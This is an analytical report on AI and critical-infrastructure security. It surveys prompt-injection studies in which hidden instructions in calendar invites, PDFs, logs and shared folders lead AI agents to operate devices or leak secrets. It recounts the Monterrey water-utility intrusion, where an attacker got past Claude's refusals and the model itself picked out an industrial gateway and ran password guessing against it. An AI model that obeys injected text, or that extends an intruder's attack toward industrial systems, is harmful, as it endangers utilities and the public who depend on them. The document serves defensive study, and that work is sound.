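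A language model has no such second part, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark a document as data, or train the model to prioritize their instructions. Both measures make the model less likely to follow an injected sentence, but neither makes it impossible. David C therefore thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection.

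He compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into acting for them. Designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the agent can, and limit the tools accordingly. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Better models lower the risk. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested injections hidden in security logs, reports that production-class models now largely resist direct commands to ignore their instructions. Less obvious wording still works on many models.

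### Demonstrations on real and simulated equipment

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants in their own accounts and made them operate real home devices. They put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation, which the assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user's next routine reply, the assistant opened the windows of an apartment, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

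Google had tried to keep such functions apart. Only a central model, the orchestrator, could start another agent, and each agent's working text stayed private. But the calendar agent had to pass its output to the orchestrator, and the injected instruction went with it. Anyone who could send an invitation could therefore reach the boiler. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 scenarios and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. The ratings come from a scoring scheme, not repeated trials, so the study shows that the attacks can work but doesn't measure how often. After the researchers reported the problem, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers that look for injected text, and stricter handling of links.

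A pseudonymous blogger tried a similar attack on industrial software. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, veganmosfet (2025) connected Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of a Siemens SCADA system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. When asked to summarise a PDF containing invisible text, the assistant wrote the summary and also sent the command to switch on a pump. The damaged machinery described in the post is fictional. In a follow-up, veganmosfet (2025) used a web page instead of a PDF to switch on a pump in a SCADA application, and reported that every model tested failed.

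Larger tests have used office and cloud systems. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 attacks in cloud server logs and gave the logs to agents that diagnose faults and run repairs. Shah ran every attack five times on each of eight models. Agents instructed to fix problems ran the injected command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Plant alarms and event logs also contain free text, but these percentages can't be assumed to apply to plants because the tools and wording are different.

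*APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in shared work folders. In one type of attack, injected notes succeeded 67% of the time against GLM 5.3 Flash. One task was to analyse power-cut statistics for a grid company. The agent found a note in the folder and copied the project's passphrase to a place where others could read it. It also completed the analysis correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

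*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) simulates a nuclear control room with five language-model agents as its operators. An attacker could send up to ten messages per session, posing for example as a manager or a vendor. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions. Across 149 recorded sessions replayed against four models, the attacker succeeded in 8.7% to 12.1%, depending on the model. In a separate round, the attacking model wrote new messages for each defender and succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the plant is a text simulator, the results describe how agents respond to pressure, not how a reactor would behave. None of the four models tested is its developer's largest.

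*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) simulated an agent that could open lines, change generator output and disconnect customers on a 14-bus power grid. It used a random command generator in place of the language model, so it tests defences but does not show how easily an injection would manipulate a real model.

| Study | What the agent could operate | Real or simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues | Windows, boiler, lights | Real home devices | Each action shown to work |
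| veganmosfet | A pump in SCADA software | Mock-up | Pump command sent |
| Shah | Repair commands for cloud systems | Test harness, no plant | 0% to 86.2% of trials |
| *APEX-Harm* | Files in a shared folder | Test workspace, no plant | 67% for one model and attack type |
| Lee and colleagues | A nuclear plant | Text simulator | 8.7% to 12.1% of replayed sessions |
| Rafy | Lines, generators, customer supply | Simulated grid, no language model | Tests defences only |

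None of these studies documents a real attack on infrastructure by this route. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection among the risks to operational technology but cite no incident. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of safety, because attackers have had few targets while language models in control rooms are still mostly being trialled, and because a hijacked agent's command can look like an ordinary one in the SCADA log.

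### How small rates add up

Suppose each hostile document has a 2% chance of making the assistant issue a harmful command, and 200 such documents reach it over a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. With only 35 documents, the chance of at least one success is already slightly above 50%.

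Reducing the rate to 0.1% per document still leaves an 18% chance of at least one failure over 200 documents. To bring that chance below 1%, the utility would need a rate of about one in 20,000. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 trials without a failure. Shah ran 160 trials per model in each condition. A model with a true rate of 1% would get through 160 independent trials without a failure about one time in five, so zero failures on such a test doesn't mean that the assistant is safe to connect to a pump.

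Real attempts are not independent, which can greatly change an attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose that 2% of possible wordings always work on the assistant's model and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and copies it into all 200 documents has a 2% chance of success, because every copy has the same result. Using ten different wordings raises the chance to about 18%, and using 200 raises it to about 98%.

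Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such patterns exist. Of the 149 replayed attacks, 50 defeated at least one model but none defeated all four. GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 22.6% of the attacks that impersonated an authority and in 4.9% of those that escalated gradually. These weak spots do not show up in an average rate. An attacker who can see which attempts fail will look for the weak spots, and could then do better than the calculation that assumes independent attempts implies. The utility can also use failed attempts as a warning, so David C recommends logging them.

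### Testing the defences on the pump

If the assistant can only read plant data, the injected sentence cannot make it call a pump function. Read-only access is the most effective single defence, provided that the login enforces it. Telling the model not to act is much weaker. When Shah instructed agents not to carry out fixes, most models stopped running the injected commands, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran them in 30% of trials. CISA and ASD's ACSC favour pushing copies of the data out of the plant network, so that the AI system has no standing connection back in.

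A read-only assistant can still give bad advice or leak information. The agent in *APEX-Harm* gave away a passphrase using only a shared folder, and a water utility's tickets may contain network diagrams that would help a later intruder. An injection could also make the assistant recommend the wrong stop level to the engineer, who then enters it by hand.

Some utilities will want an assistant that can act. They can separate its privileges, reducing its permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. David C takes this rule from a public discussion between two software developers. The utility would never let the contractor set the pump directly, so once the assistant has opened the contractor's PDF, the software would withdraw the pump function for the rest of that session. This protects the pump even if the model follows the injected sentence.

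Most of what a maintenance assistant reads comes from outside, including the vendor's manuals, so a strict rule would leave it unable to act most of the time. The restriction also has to stay attached to outside text when that text is passed on or rewritten. In the Gemini attacks, one agent passed the instruction to another as ordinary output. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) warns that companies use language models to turn existing industrial documents into new ones, which later technical work relies on. If the assistant summarises the contractor's report and saves the summary as an internal note, the software may treat the note as trusted.

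Tools can carry an attack. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes how an attacker can place an instruction in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. Automated scanners may not catch this. According to Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile*, researchers built 120 malicious MCP servers, and one of the two scanners they tried identified four of them. A utility should therefore choose its connectors itself and keep the list short.

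Fixed safety interlocks don't depend on the text. In the example, a float switch near the top of the tank could cut power to the pump regardless of the PLC's settings, and the PLC could reject any stop level above a fixed maximum. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and cooling systems, likewise calls for hard-coded limits outside the model and an operator override that works when the model is unavailable.

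Rafy tested a more flexible version for the grid. Before releasing a command, ordinary software calculates the resulting power flows and blocks anything that would overload a line, cut off part of the network or disconnect too many customers. The stand-in for the hijacked agent proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. All 421 went through when there was no check, and also when the only check was that each command had the correct format. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 through. The physical check blocked all 421 and typically took less than a millisecond.

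That perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, because the study used the same grid model to define unsafe commands and to choose which commands to block. The check approved 5.63% of the unsafe commands when real loads differed from the modelled ones by up to 20%, and 30.09% when the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed. The study set the modelled capacity of its busier lines 35% above their normal flow, so a 20% shortfall leaves them a margin of only 8%. Like any power-flow check, it also fails if false data has corrupted the state estimate.

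Interlocks stop only the harms that engineers foresaw. An assistant that stays within its limits could still keep the tank low before a day of heavy demand, or start and stop the pump until the motor wears out. Rafy's check examines one command at a time and wouldn't detect such a pattern. Many research systems lack even this protection. Three of the four grid agents he lists that can execute actions have no explicit physical check.

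Input filters scan documents before the model reads them. In Shah's tests of commercial filters, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks in the logs and Google's caught none, although both detected the same attacks without the surrounding log text. An attacker can also keep rephrasing an instruction. Even if a filter halved the 2% success rate in the example, the attacker would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. Filters are therefore useful mainly as an addition to firmer limits.

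A second model that reviews the first may help or hurt security. In one configuration of the nuclear simulation, adding a safety adviser cut the attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the same change raised the rate from 33.3% to 43.1%. Haiku also played the adviser, and in that role it approved many requests from attackers impersonating an authority. Each rate comes from 72 sessions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A utility would have to retest its safeguards whenever it changed models.

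### Approval by habit

The utility could also require a person to approve every change to the pump. This would stop the overflow if the engineer noticed that the new level was higher than the tank. If engineers caught 90% of the harmful commands, the rate in the example would fall from 2% to 0.2% per document, and the chance of at least one success in 200 would drop from 98% to 33%. If they caught half, that chance would be 87%.

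It is hard to stay vigilant when almost every request is legitimate. In the example, 200 hostile documents produce about four harmful commands a year. An assistant that requests approval 20 times a day does so 7,300 times a year, so an engineer could work for months without seeing a request that should be refused. In veganmosfet's story, the engineer has grown tired of the prompts and clicked "always accept", which turns them off. That detail is invented but plausible. The published tests don't measure how often plant operators approve commands without reading them, which a utility would need to know.

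Attackers can also target the approval step. Lee and colleagues included attacks that tried to get approval for dangerous actions. Depending on the model, one to three of 14 replayed sessions ended in the loss of a safety function. The study used a fixed set of rules in place of a human approver, so it tested how agents handle an approval requirement but not how tired people decide what to approve.

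If the assistant writes the explanation on the approval screen, an injected sentence can shape that explanation as well as the command, and the engineer may read that the change is routine maintenance. Ordinary software should instead build the screen from the command itself and show the old level, the new level, the height of the tank and the documents the assistant had read. Engineers would also have fewer requests to approve without checking if the system asked for approval only when a change matters.

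### Wrong advice without an attacker

Language models also make mistakes when the documents they read are harmless. If the link to the historian fails while the engineer is asking about the tank, the assistant may reply with a plausible level that no sensor measured. It may also quote a pressure limit from the wrong pump's manual. CISA and ASD's ACSC cite such inventions when they advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

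*Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) cites a GPT-assisted analysis that identified waste in a cooling plant with 89.17% accuracy over a year of data. That accuracy is useful for finding savings, where a mistake wastes some of an engineer's time, but an error rate of about one in nine would be unacceptable for deciding whether a pump is safe to restart.

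Some mistakes also pass the usual software checks. According to the HVAC review, a model can write a building simulation file that runs correctly but describes the wrong layout or operating schedule. In the water utility, a work order with every field filled in could still name the wrong valve.

Developers often reduce invented answers through retrieval, fetching relevant documents and basing the reply on them. The HVAC review recommends retrieval from trusted sources. But each document is another place where an attacker can hide an instruction, so retrieval from a folder that contractors can write to reduces one risk and adds another. For readings, the utility can avoid this tradeoff by having ordinary software copy the value and its timestamp from the historian straight to the screen. The engineer then sees the recorded value next to whatever the model wrote about it.

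People may stop making that comparison if the assistant is usually right. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who depend on AI can miss problems it fails to detect and lose the skills to run equipment manually. A utility whose staff no longer practise manual operation would take longer to recover from an attack or an ordinary fault, because they could not restore service by hand as the Ukrainian crews did. Regular drills with the assistant switched off would preserve those skills and show whether staff can still tell when its advice is wrong.

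## The intrusion at a Mexican water utility, 2025–2026

In January 2026, an attacker who had broken into the office network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, in northern Mexico, used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Unlike in the attacks described so far, the AI did not belong to the utility. Claude identified a server linked to the industrial systems and tried to guess its password, although the attacker hadn't asked it to look for industrial systems. The guesses failed. The attacker left records of their work with the AI models exposed, so investigators could attribute many of the steps to either the person or the AI.

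### The wider campaign

The attack on the utility was part of a campaign that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, uncovered and described in a technical report in April 2026. Gambit counts nine victims, including the national electoral institute and several state governments. According to a summary of Gambit's report, SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), the attacker began preparing in November 2025, broke into the federal tax authority in late December and continued until mid-February. The attacker took 195 million taxpayer records from the tax authority and built a system that forged tax certificates from live government data.

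Gambit found the evidence while testing new ways to watch hackers online. The material was publicly accessible and included long conversations with Claude about the break-ins, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes a similar find, a server that the same attacker used to control hacked machines and had failed to secure. The conversations on it covered six Mexican government bodies that the attacker compromised between 27 December and 4 January. Trend Micro's findings support Gambit's account of how the attacker worked. The details of the intrusion at the utility come from Gambit's material and from Dragos, an industrial security company that Gambit asked to examine that material.

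Claude at first refused to help the attacker, who claimed to be doing authorised security testing but also wanted the logs deleted. It objected that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker got past the refusals and was running code on a tax authority server about 40 minutes after the first refusal. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes Gambit's Eyal Sela as saying that Claude continued to refuse some requests throughout the campaign.

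### From the office network to the gateway

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artefacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it. Claude found a server hosting a vNode industrial gateway and a SCADA platform. This software passes data between plant equipment and office systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through an internal web page. In the Purdue model, it belongs near the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

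Claude recognised the gateway as a possible way into the plant and rated it a valuable target. It noticed that the login page required only a single password and recommended guessing it. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and passwords specific to the utility, and tried them on the page automatically. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports two rounds of guesses, after which the attacker gave up on the gateway and went back to stealing data. SOCRadar lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bid records as taken from the utility. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the control environment.

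A correct guess wouldn't necessarily have let the attacker stop a pump. That would have depended on which controls the utility had made available through the platform, and on whether the attacker or Claude could work out what each one did.

### What the person decided and what the models did

| Step | The attacker | The models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Targeted government bodies and asked Claude where else to find identity records | No independent choice of victim reported |
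| Building tools | Gave feedback and corrections | Claude wrote, tested and revised the code |
| Exploring the utility | Ordered a broad search of the network | Claude found the gateway and ranked it highly |
| Guessing the password | Did not stop it | Claude recommended it, prepared the lists and ran them |
| Analysing data | Fed the results back to Claude | GPT models sorted the data and wrote reports in Spanish |
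| After the guesses failed | Turned to data theft | No part reported |

Claude did most of the technical work. The largest tool it wrote was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules for use after a break-in, for tasks such as mapping a network, collecting passwords and searching databases. Claude also wrote a system for sending commands to hacked machines, which went from a basic version to what Dragos calls production grade within two days. OpenAI's GPT models did the analysis. At the tax authority, GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 structured reports.

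Across the campaign, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts and Claude executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so Claude had room to make small decisions, such as which server to examine next. But the attacker also prompted it about 32 times per session on average. Trend Micro likewise found that the attacker supervised Claude, interrupting and correcting it when it went in the wrong direction. According to SOCRadar, the attacker had approved some types of command in advance, and so may not have seen every command before it ran.

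The intrusion as a whole is plainly misuse, but it is less clear who decided to attack the gateway. Dragos describes Claude as proposing and carrying out the guesses, and doesn't report whether the attacker approved them first. The attacker was supervising Claude and there were two rounds of guesses, so the attacker probably at least knew about them and let Claude continue.

### How the companies and victims responded

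Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the attacker had bypassed Claude's guardrails after repeated attempts. It told reporters that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that can disrupt misuse, but gave no figures for how often they would have stopped a campaign like this one.

OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said that its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. The models may have refused openly malicious requests but processed the server data, since summarising configurations and open ports is also ordinary work for an IT department. OpenAI made its statement in February, before Gambit published its full findings, so it may not have been responding to the evidence about the reports.

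The victims have confirmed little. Claims Journal reports that the electoral institute had identified no unauthorised access in recent months and that the state of Jalisco denied a breach, but Gambit lists records stolen from both. The utility did not immediately comment. Outsiders can't settle these disagreements without the victims' logs. The same gap affects the Monterrey case, where Dragos could see what the attacker's tools did and recorded, but its public account doesn't include the utility's side.

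The number of victims is uncertain. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the download page for its full report, gives 11 government organisations plus the utility, while Gambit gives a total of nine.

### A target nobody asked for

Dragos emphasizes most how Claude found the gateway. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT and no real knowledge of it, and Claude supplied the idea and the background. Criminals who break into office networks far outnumber specialists who attack industrial equipment. If an AI model identifies the industrial systems for every intruder who asks for a map of the network, many more intruders will learn that they have a route towards a plant.

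"Unprompted" here means only that the attacker didn't mention industrial systems. The attacker did order a wide search of a water utility's network for useful targets, and a model that ranks what it finds there will naturally put a SCADA server near the top. Claude extended the attacker's goal to a new kind of system rather than starting its own attack.

There is fairly good evidence that the attacker had no prior interest in OT. The recovered material contains no request for industrial systems, and the attacker gave up on the gateway after two failed rounds and took procurement files. Someone who had come to disrupt the water supply would probably have tried harder. The attacker may still have had plans that never appeared in the conversations.

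Recognising the gateway also took less expertise than readers of the headline finding may assume. The vendor publishes documentation, so a curious intruder could have looked the product up. But an intruder searching hundreds of servers for identity records may never bother. Claude examined the servers quickly and knew enough about each to notice the unusual one, and it reached the gateway within hours of when the attacker entered the office network. Dragos judges that manual work would have taken considerably longer, but gives no figure.

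Dragos is careful about the limits of its finding. It writes that the attack techniques were already public and that current models don't provide new capabilities specific to industrial control systems. It also hasn't seen autonomous AI compromise or disrupt infrastructure in its real-world investigations. Dragos is less careful in its marketing, where a promotional page advertises the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", although the attack got no further than a login page. Even the technical account refers to a "viable" path into OT, although the attempt to use it failed.

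Other accounts went further, including one in the Small Wars Journal (2026), which said the attackers used AI to move from the office network into OT, along a path they "could not have navigated without AI assistance". The claim that they reached OT contradicts Dragos, which saw no breach there. Nobody has tested whether they would have needed AI to do it.

### How much the AI helped

An experiment can measure uplift by giving similar people the same task with and without a model. The Monterrey intrusion is a single case with AI and has no comparison case, so any estimate of uplift depends on assumptions about how the intrusion would have gone without AI.

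The best-supported gain is speed. Dragos estimates that Claude reduced days or weeks of tool development to hours, and the two-day command system is consistent with that. But the estimate assumes that the attacker would otherwise have written similar tools by hand. Claude built its large script from public techniques, and free hacking tools already do much of the same work. An attacker without AI would probably have downloaded those, which takes minutes. Claude would then have saved time mostly by adapting the tools to each network and fixing them when they failed. Another advantage, according to Trend Micro, is that security software often recognises well-known tools but is less likely to recognise newly written scripts.

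The attacker's initial skill is also hard to judge. The attacker asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems and left servers exposed to the internet, which suggests inexperience. But the attacker also prepared for weeks and started the campaign with an organised project and a penetration-testing guide. SOCRadar describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. One person doing all this in under three months would be much stronger evidence of uplift than five people doing it.

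Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Dragos and Trend Micro found only that the attacker used Spanish, and Gambit doesn't believe a foreign government was involved. The security company CloudSEK later linked a similar campaign, with medium confidence, to a group called Mexican Mafia, but noted that the Gambit case had not been attributed to that group. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, tracked the similar campaign into June 2026 and found municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador among those affected. The campaign's operators also seemed to rely on language models, and they too left their infrastructure exposed.

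CloudSEK's history of Mexican Mafia gives a rough idea of what attackers could do to Mexican institutions before the 2025–2026 campaign. In August 2024, the group broke into Mexico City's courts and offered more than 300,000 user credentials for sale. Its leader claimed that the break-in took 10 to 15 minutes because the systems were old and unpatched. CloudSEK's account of these attacks doesn't mention AI. They aren't a proper comparison group, because the targets were different and some of the group's other claims are disputed. Still, they suggest that a good part of the later campaign's success came from weak defences that attackers could already exploit.

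On the industrial side, AI probably made this attacker more likely to notice and try the gateway, perhaps much more likely. It didn't get the attacker through, and the case doesn't show whether Claude could have operated the plant's equipment. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), an alert from the water sector's information-sharing body, concludes that AI widens the pool of attackers "capable of targeting OT systems". That is reasonable if "targeting" means finding and trying a way in.

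Dragos and Gambit also have commercial interests that bear on their claims. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, and Gambit released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos's statements that the techniques were old and that it saw no OT breach deserve extra weight, because a more alarming account would have been better for its business. Dragos would profit if utilities followed its advice to add detection inside their industrial networks, though that advice may well be right.

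### The defences that held and the ones that were missing

The immediate obstacle was a password that wasn't on Claude's lists. AI helps guess passwords that are defaults or are based on something like the utility's name, because a model can quickly find the vendor's manual and produce likely variations. It is little help against a random password. Twelve random lowercase letters and digits give about 4.7 × 10^18 possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand guesses per second would take about 150 million years.

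The office network was also harder to move through than those of other victims. SOCRadar credits better patching and maintenance, careful handling of passwords, and SMB signing. SMB is the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. Signing adds a cryptographic check to each message, so an intruder can't intercept another machine's login and pass it on as their own. According to Trend Micro, the agent attempted this kind of relay attack during the campaign. Trend Micro also found that the attacker failed against some other well-configured networks, where the agent could find no way to spread.

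The network's layout let an intruder in the office network reach the login page of a system that monitors and controls industrial equipment, and a single password protected that system. Proper segmentation would have put a barrier between the attacker and the login page, and Claude might never have found the page. A second login factor, such as a code from a physical token, would have kept the attacker out even with the right password. Both are standard measures that work whether a person or an AI is guessing the password.

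Dragos argues that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve. Prevention only narrowly worked at Monterrey, where the last barrier Dragos describes was one password. The accounts of the case mention no alarm at the utility. Gambit did not find the evidence until late February, and found it because the attacker had left it exposed. Few employees have reason to log in to an industrial gateway, so a long run of failed passwords there should stand out. A simple rule that locks the page after several failures and alerts an engineer would have caught the attempts in January. A lockout there need not shut anyone out of the controls in an emergency, because this is a gateway and not an operator's console.

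## The 2026 attacks on internet-exposed controllers

In July 2026, attackers changed the settings of American water utilities' programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which anyone on the internet could reach. Utilities in at least 12 states reported attacks, and some lost control of pumps and wells. Many American water utilities had less protection than the one in Monterrey, where a single password kept the attacker out of the industrial gateway. In August, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a different make of controller. No public evidence shows that AI played a part in the water disruptions, although some news coverage reported the two as one story.

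### From the April warning to the July attacks

On 7 April 2026, in the sixth week of the war between the US and Iran, six US government bodies, including the FBI, warned in the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, 2026) that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting internet-facing controllers, including ones made by Rockwell Automation. The EPA (2026), which regulates drinking water, added that the hackers had in some cases disrupted equipment at water and wastewater systems. The FBI and its partners updated the advisory on 22 July.

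Four days later the attacks reached Minnesota. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that hackers targeted about 30 of the state's water systems on the night of 26 July and the following morning. On 30 July, the FBI and the EPA described the method in the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers connected to two older Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, then changed each controller's network address and set a new password. The SCADA software kept trying to connect to the old address, and staff who found the new address still couldn't log in.

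A PLC doesn't need SCADA to run its program, so a pump with a locked controller may keep filling its tank. According to the FBI, the effect of the attacks depended on whether the device only monitored equipment or also controlled it, which model it was, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. At least one organisation also found that the programs on its controllers had changed at several sites. That is more serious than a lockout because a changed program can make a pump behave differently even after operators regain access. Restoring a backup that contains the same change would reintroduce the problem.

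### What happened to the water

The FBI received reports of lost pressure and flooding, and CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Lost pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In a memo that Lyngaas obtained, Minnesota's criminal investigation bureau judged that the attackers probably wanted this result. The bureau inferred their purpose from their actions, and nobody has published an order or a message from the attackers that confirms it.

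Most places had only minor disruption. In the small city of Braham, workers noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. They isolated the controller, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. No household lost water, because the tower normally holds about two days' supply. South St. Paul switched to manual operation without interrupting service. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that operators in Michigan kept nine affected systems running safely.

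The water authority in Clayton County, Georgia, confirmed a temporary disruption to service in part of the county and told customers to boil their water until tests showed it was safe, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*. The disruption probably came from the Georgia attack in which the attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, which lowered the water pressure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, rated that attack the most damaging of the campaign, with a grade of "medium", according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026).

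The accounts differ on whether the attacks caused flooding. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that manual overrides and backup water prevented it, while the FBI lists it among the effects that victims reported. The FBI heard from the utilities directly, so some flooding probably occurred, though its notice doesn't give a location or amount. None of the accounts reports contaminated drinking water.

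### How many systems

On 30 July, the FBI and the EPA said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI since 27 July. By early August, The Record cited an ABC News count of at least 12 states. The CSIS commentary gives 12 states and 100 municipalities, but CSIS's own map, in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), shows far fewer attacks. The map is based on press reports and CSIS analysis. Its underlying table, as reproduced by Small Wars Journal, lists 55 attacks in nine states: 36 in Minnesota, 9 in Michigan, 3 in Georgia, 2 in New Jersey and one each in five other states.

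A count based largely on press reports will miss utilities that didn't disclose incidents, and it may also leave out reported activity. Lyngaas described a memo in which Wisconsin officials said they had detected malicious activity at water facilities on 27 July, but Wisconsin isn't in the CSIS table.

CISA published the first national figure in late August, reporting malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The headline refers to utilities, but CISA counted systems, and one utility can own several exposed controllers. The figure covers targeted systems, so it may include failed attempts. It also spans all of July, so it could include activity from before the Minnesota attacks, and it leaves out August. The 100 systems and the 12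 states are therefore separate measurements. Roughly 55 attacks are on public record, and the true number could be about twice as high.

CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* counts 152,000 public water systems, so even 100 systems would be only about one in 1,500. That is little evidence of how well the rest would have resisted, because nobody knows how many the attackers tried. The effects may not be limited to water. A state IT official told OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) that there was still concern about effects on transport and energy.

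### Suspicion and formal attribution

The April advisory formally attributes the earlier attacks to hackers affiliated with Iran. As of mid-August, the US government had made no such statement about the July campaign. A photo caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) says that US intelligence agencies blame Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the Minnesota attacks, but two days later OPB reported that the government had not officially said who was responsible. Both reports can be true, because intelligence agencies may hold a view the government hasn't adopted in public.

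There are good reasons to suspect Iran. The July attackers used controllers from the manufacturer named in the April warning, and Iranian groups have attacked water systems in the US and Israel for years. CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the Revolutionary Guard, also claimed responsibility. CSIS thinks these signs point to Iran, but notes that Iranian groups tend to make exaggerated or false claims about the effects of their attacks. It also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, since the war had damaged their communications and control had passed to lower levels.

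CBS News reported that investigators were also considering whether someone else had tried to look Iranian. Minnesota officials had not confirmed that one attacker was behind every incident. The method was easy to copy, because anyone who read the April advisory knew which controllers to look for, and changing a password on an unprotected one requires little skill. Technical similarity is therefore weaker evidence of who was responsible than it would be if the attacks had used a sabotage program that only a few teams could write.

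Nobody has explained why Minnesota had so many cases. Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers may have chosen the state for its prominence in that year's elections. The FBI's notice points to another possible explanation. Several victims had similar network setups installed by outside companies, so an attacker who learned to get into one could repeat the method at others. If one contractor had fitted the same modem in the same way for 30 towns, the same method could have worked on all of them. No public source shows that this happened in Minnesota, but it would explain the concentration of cases without any political motive.

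### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

On 19 August, the NSA issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA. The agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using "AI-generated exploitation scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools" against Siemens controllers in the US. The attackers used internet scanning services to find devices with outdated software, default logins or poor network segmentation. They concentrated on six sectors, including energy, water, chemicals and food.

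The disguise works because a real monitoring tool also connects to a PLC at regular intervals and reads values from its memory, such as a tank level. A security team that sees a script doing this may take it for something a contractor installed. The scripts could also write to the memory, and the advisory reports that the attackers carried out both reads and writes. In the pump example, a write could change the level at which the pump stops.

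According to the advisory, the attackers were probably conducting reconnaissance and developing tools for later disruption. An attacker who watches a controller's memory for long enough can learn which number is the tank level and which is the stop mark. This provides some of the process-specific knowledge that attackers otherwise lack. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, head of a company that tests industrial security, as calling this the first half of an attack on equipment. In his view, the second half takes little effort once the first is complete. The targets include safety controllers, which are supposed to stop a process before it becomes dangerous. The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents as possible results but reports no case of either.

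It also gives no evidence that AI wrote the scripts. It includes none of the code, names no AI model and doesn't explain how the agencies reached their conclusion. They might have recovered an attacker's conversations with a model, as investigators did in the Monterrey case, or received account records from an AI company. Or they might have judged by the code's style, which would be much weaker evidence. Intelligence agencies often withhold such details to protect their sources, and the claim is quite likely to be true, since programmers of every kind now use AI to write scripts.

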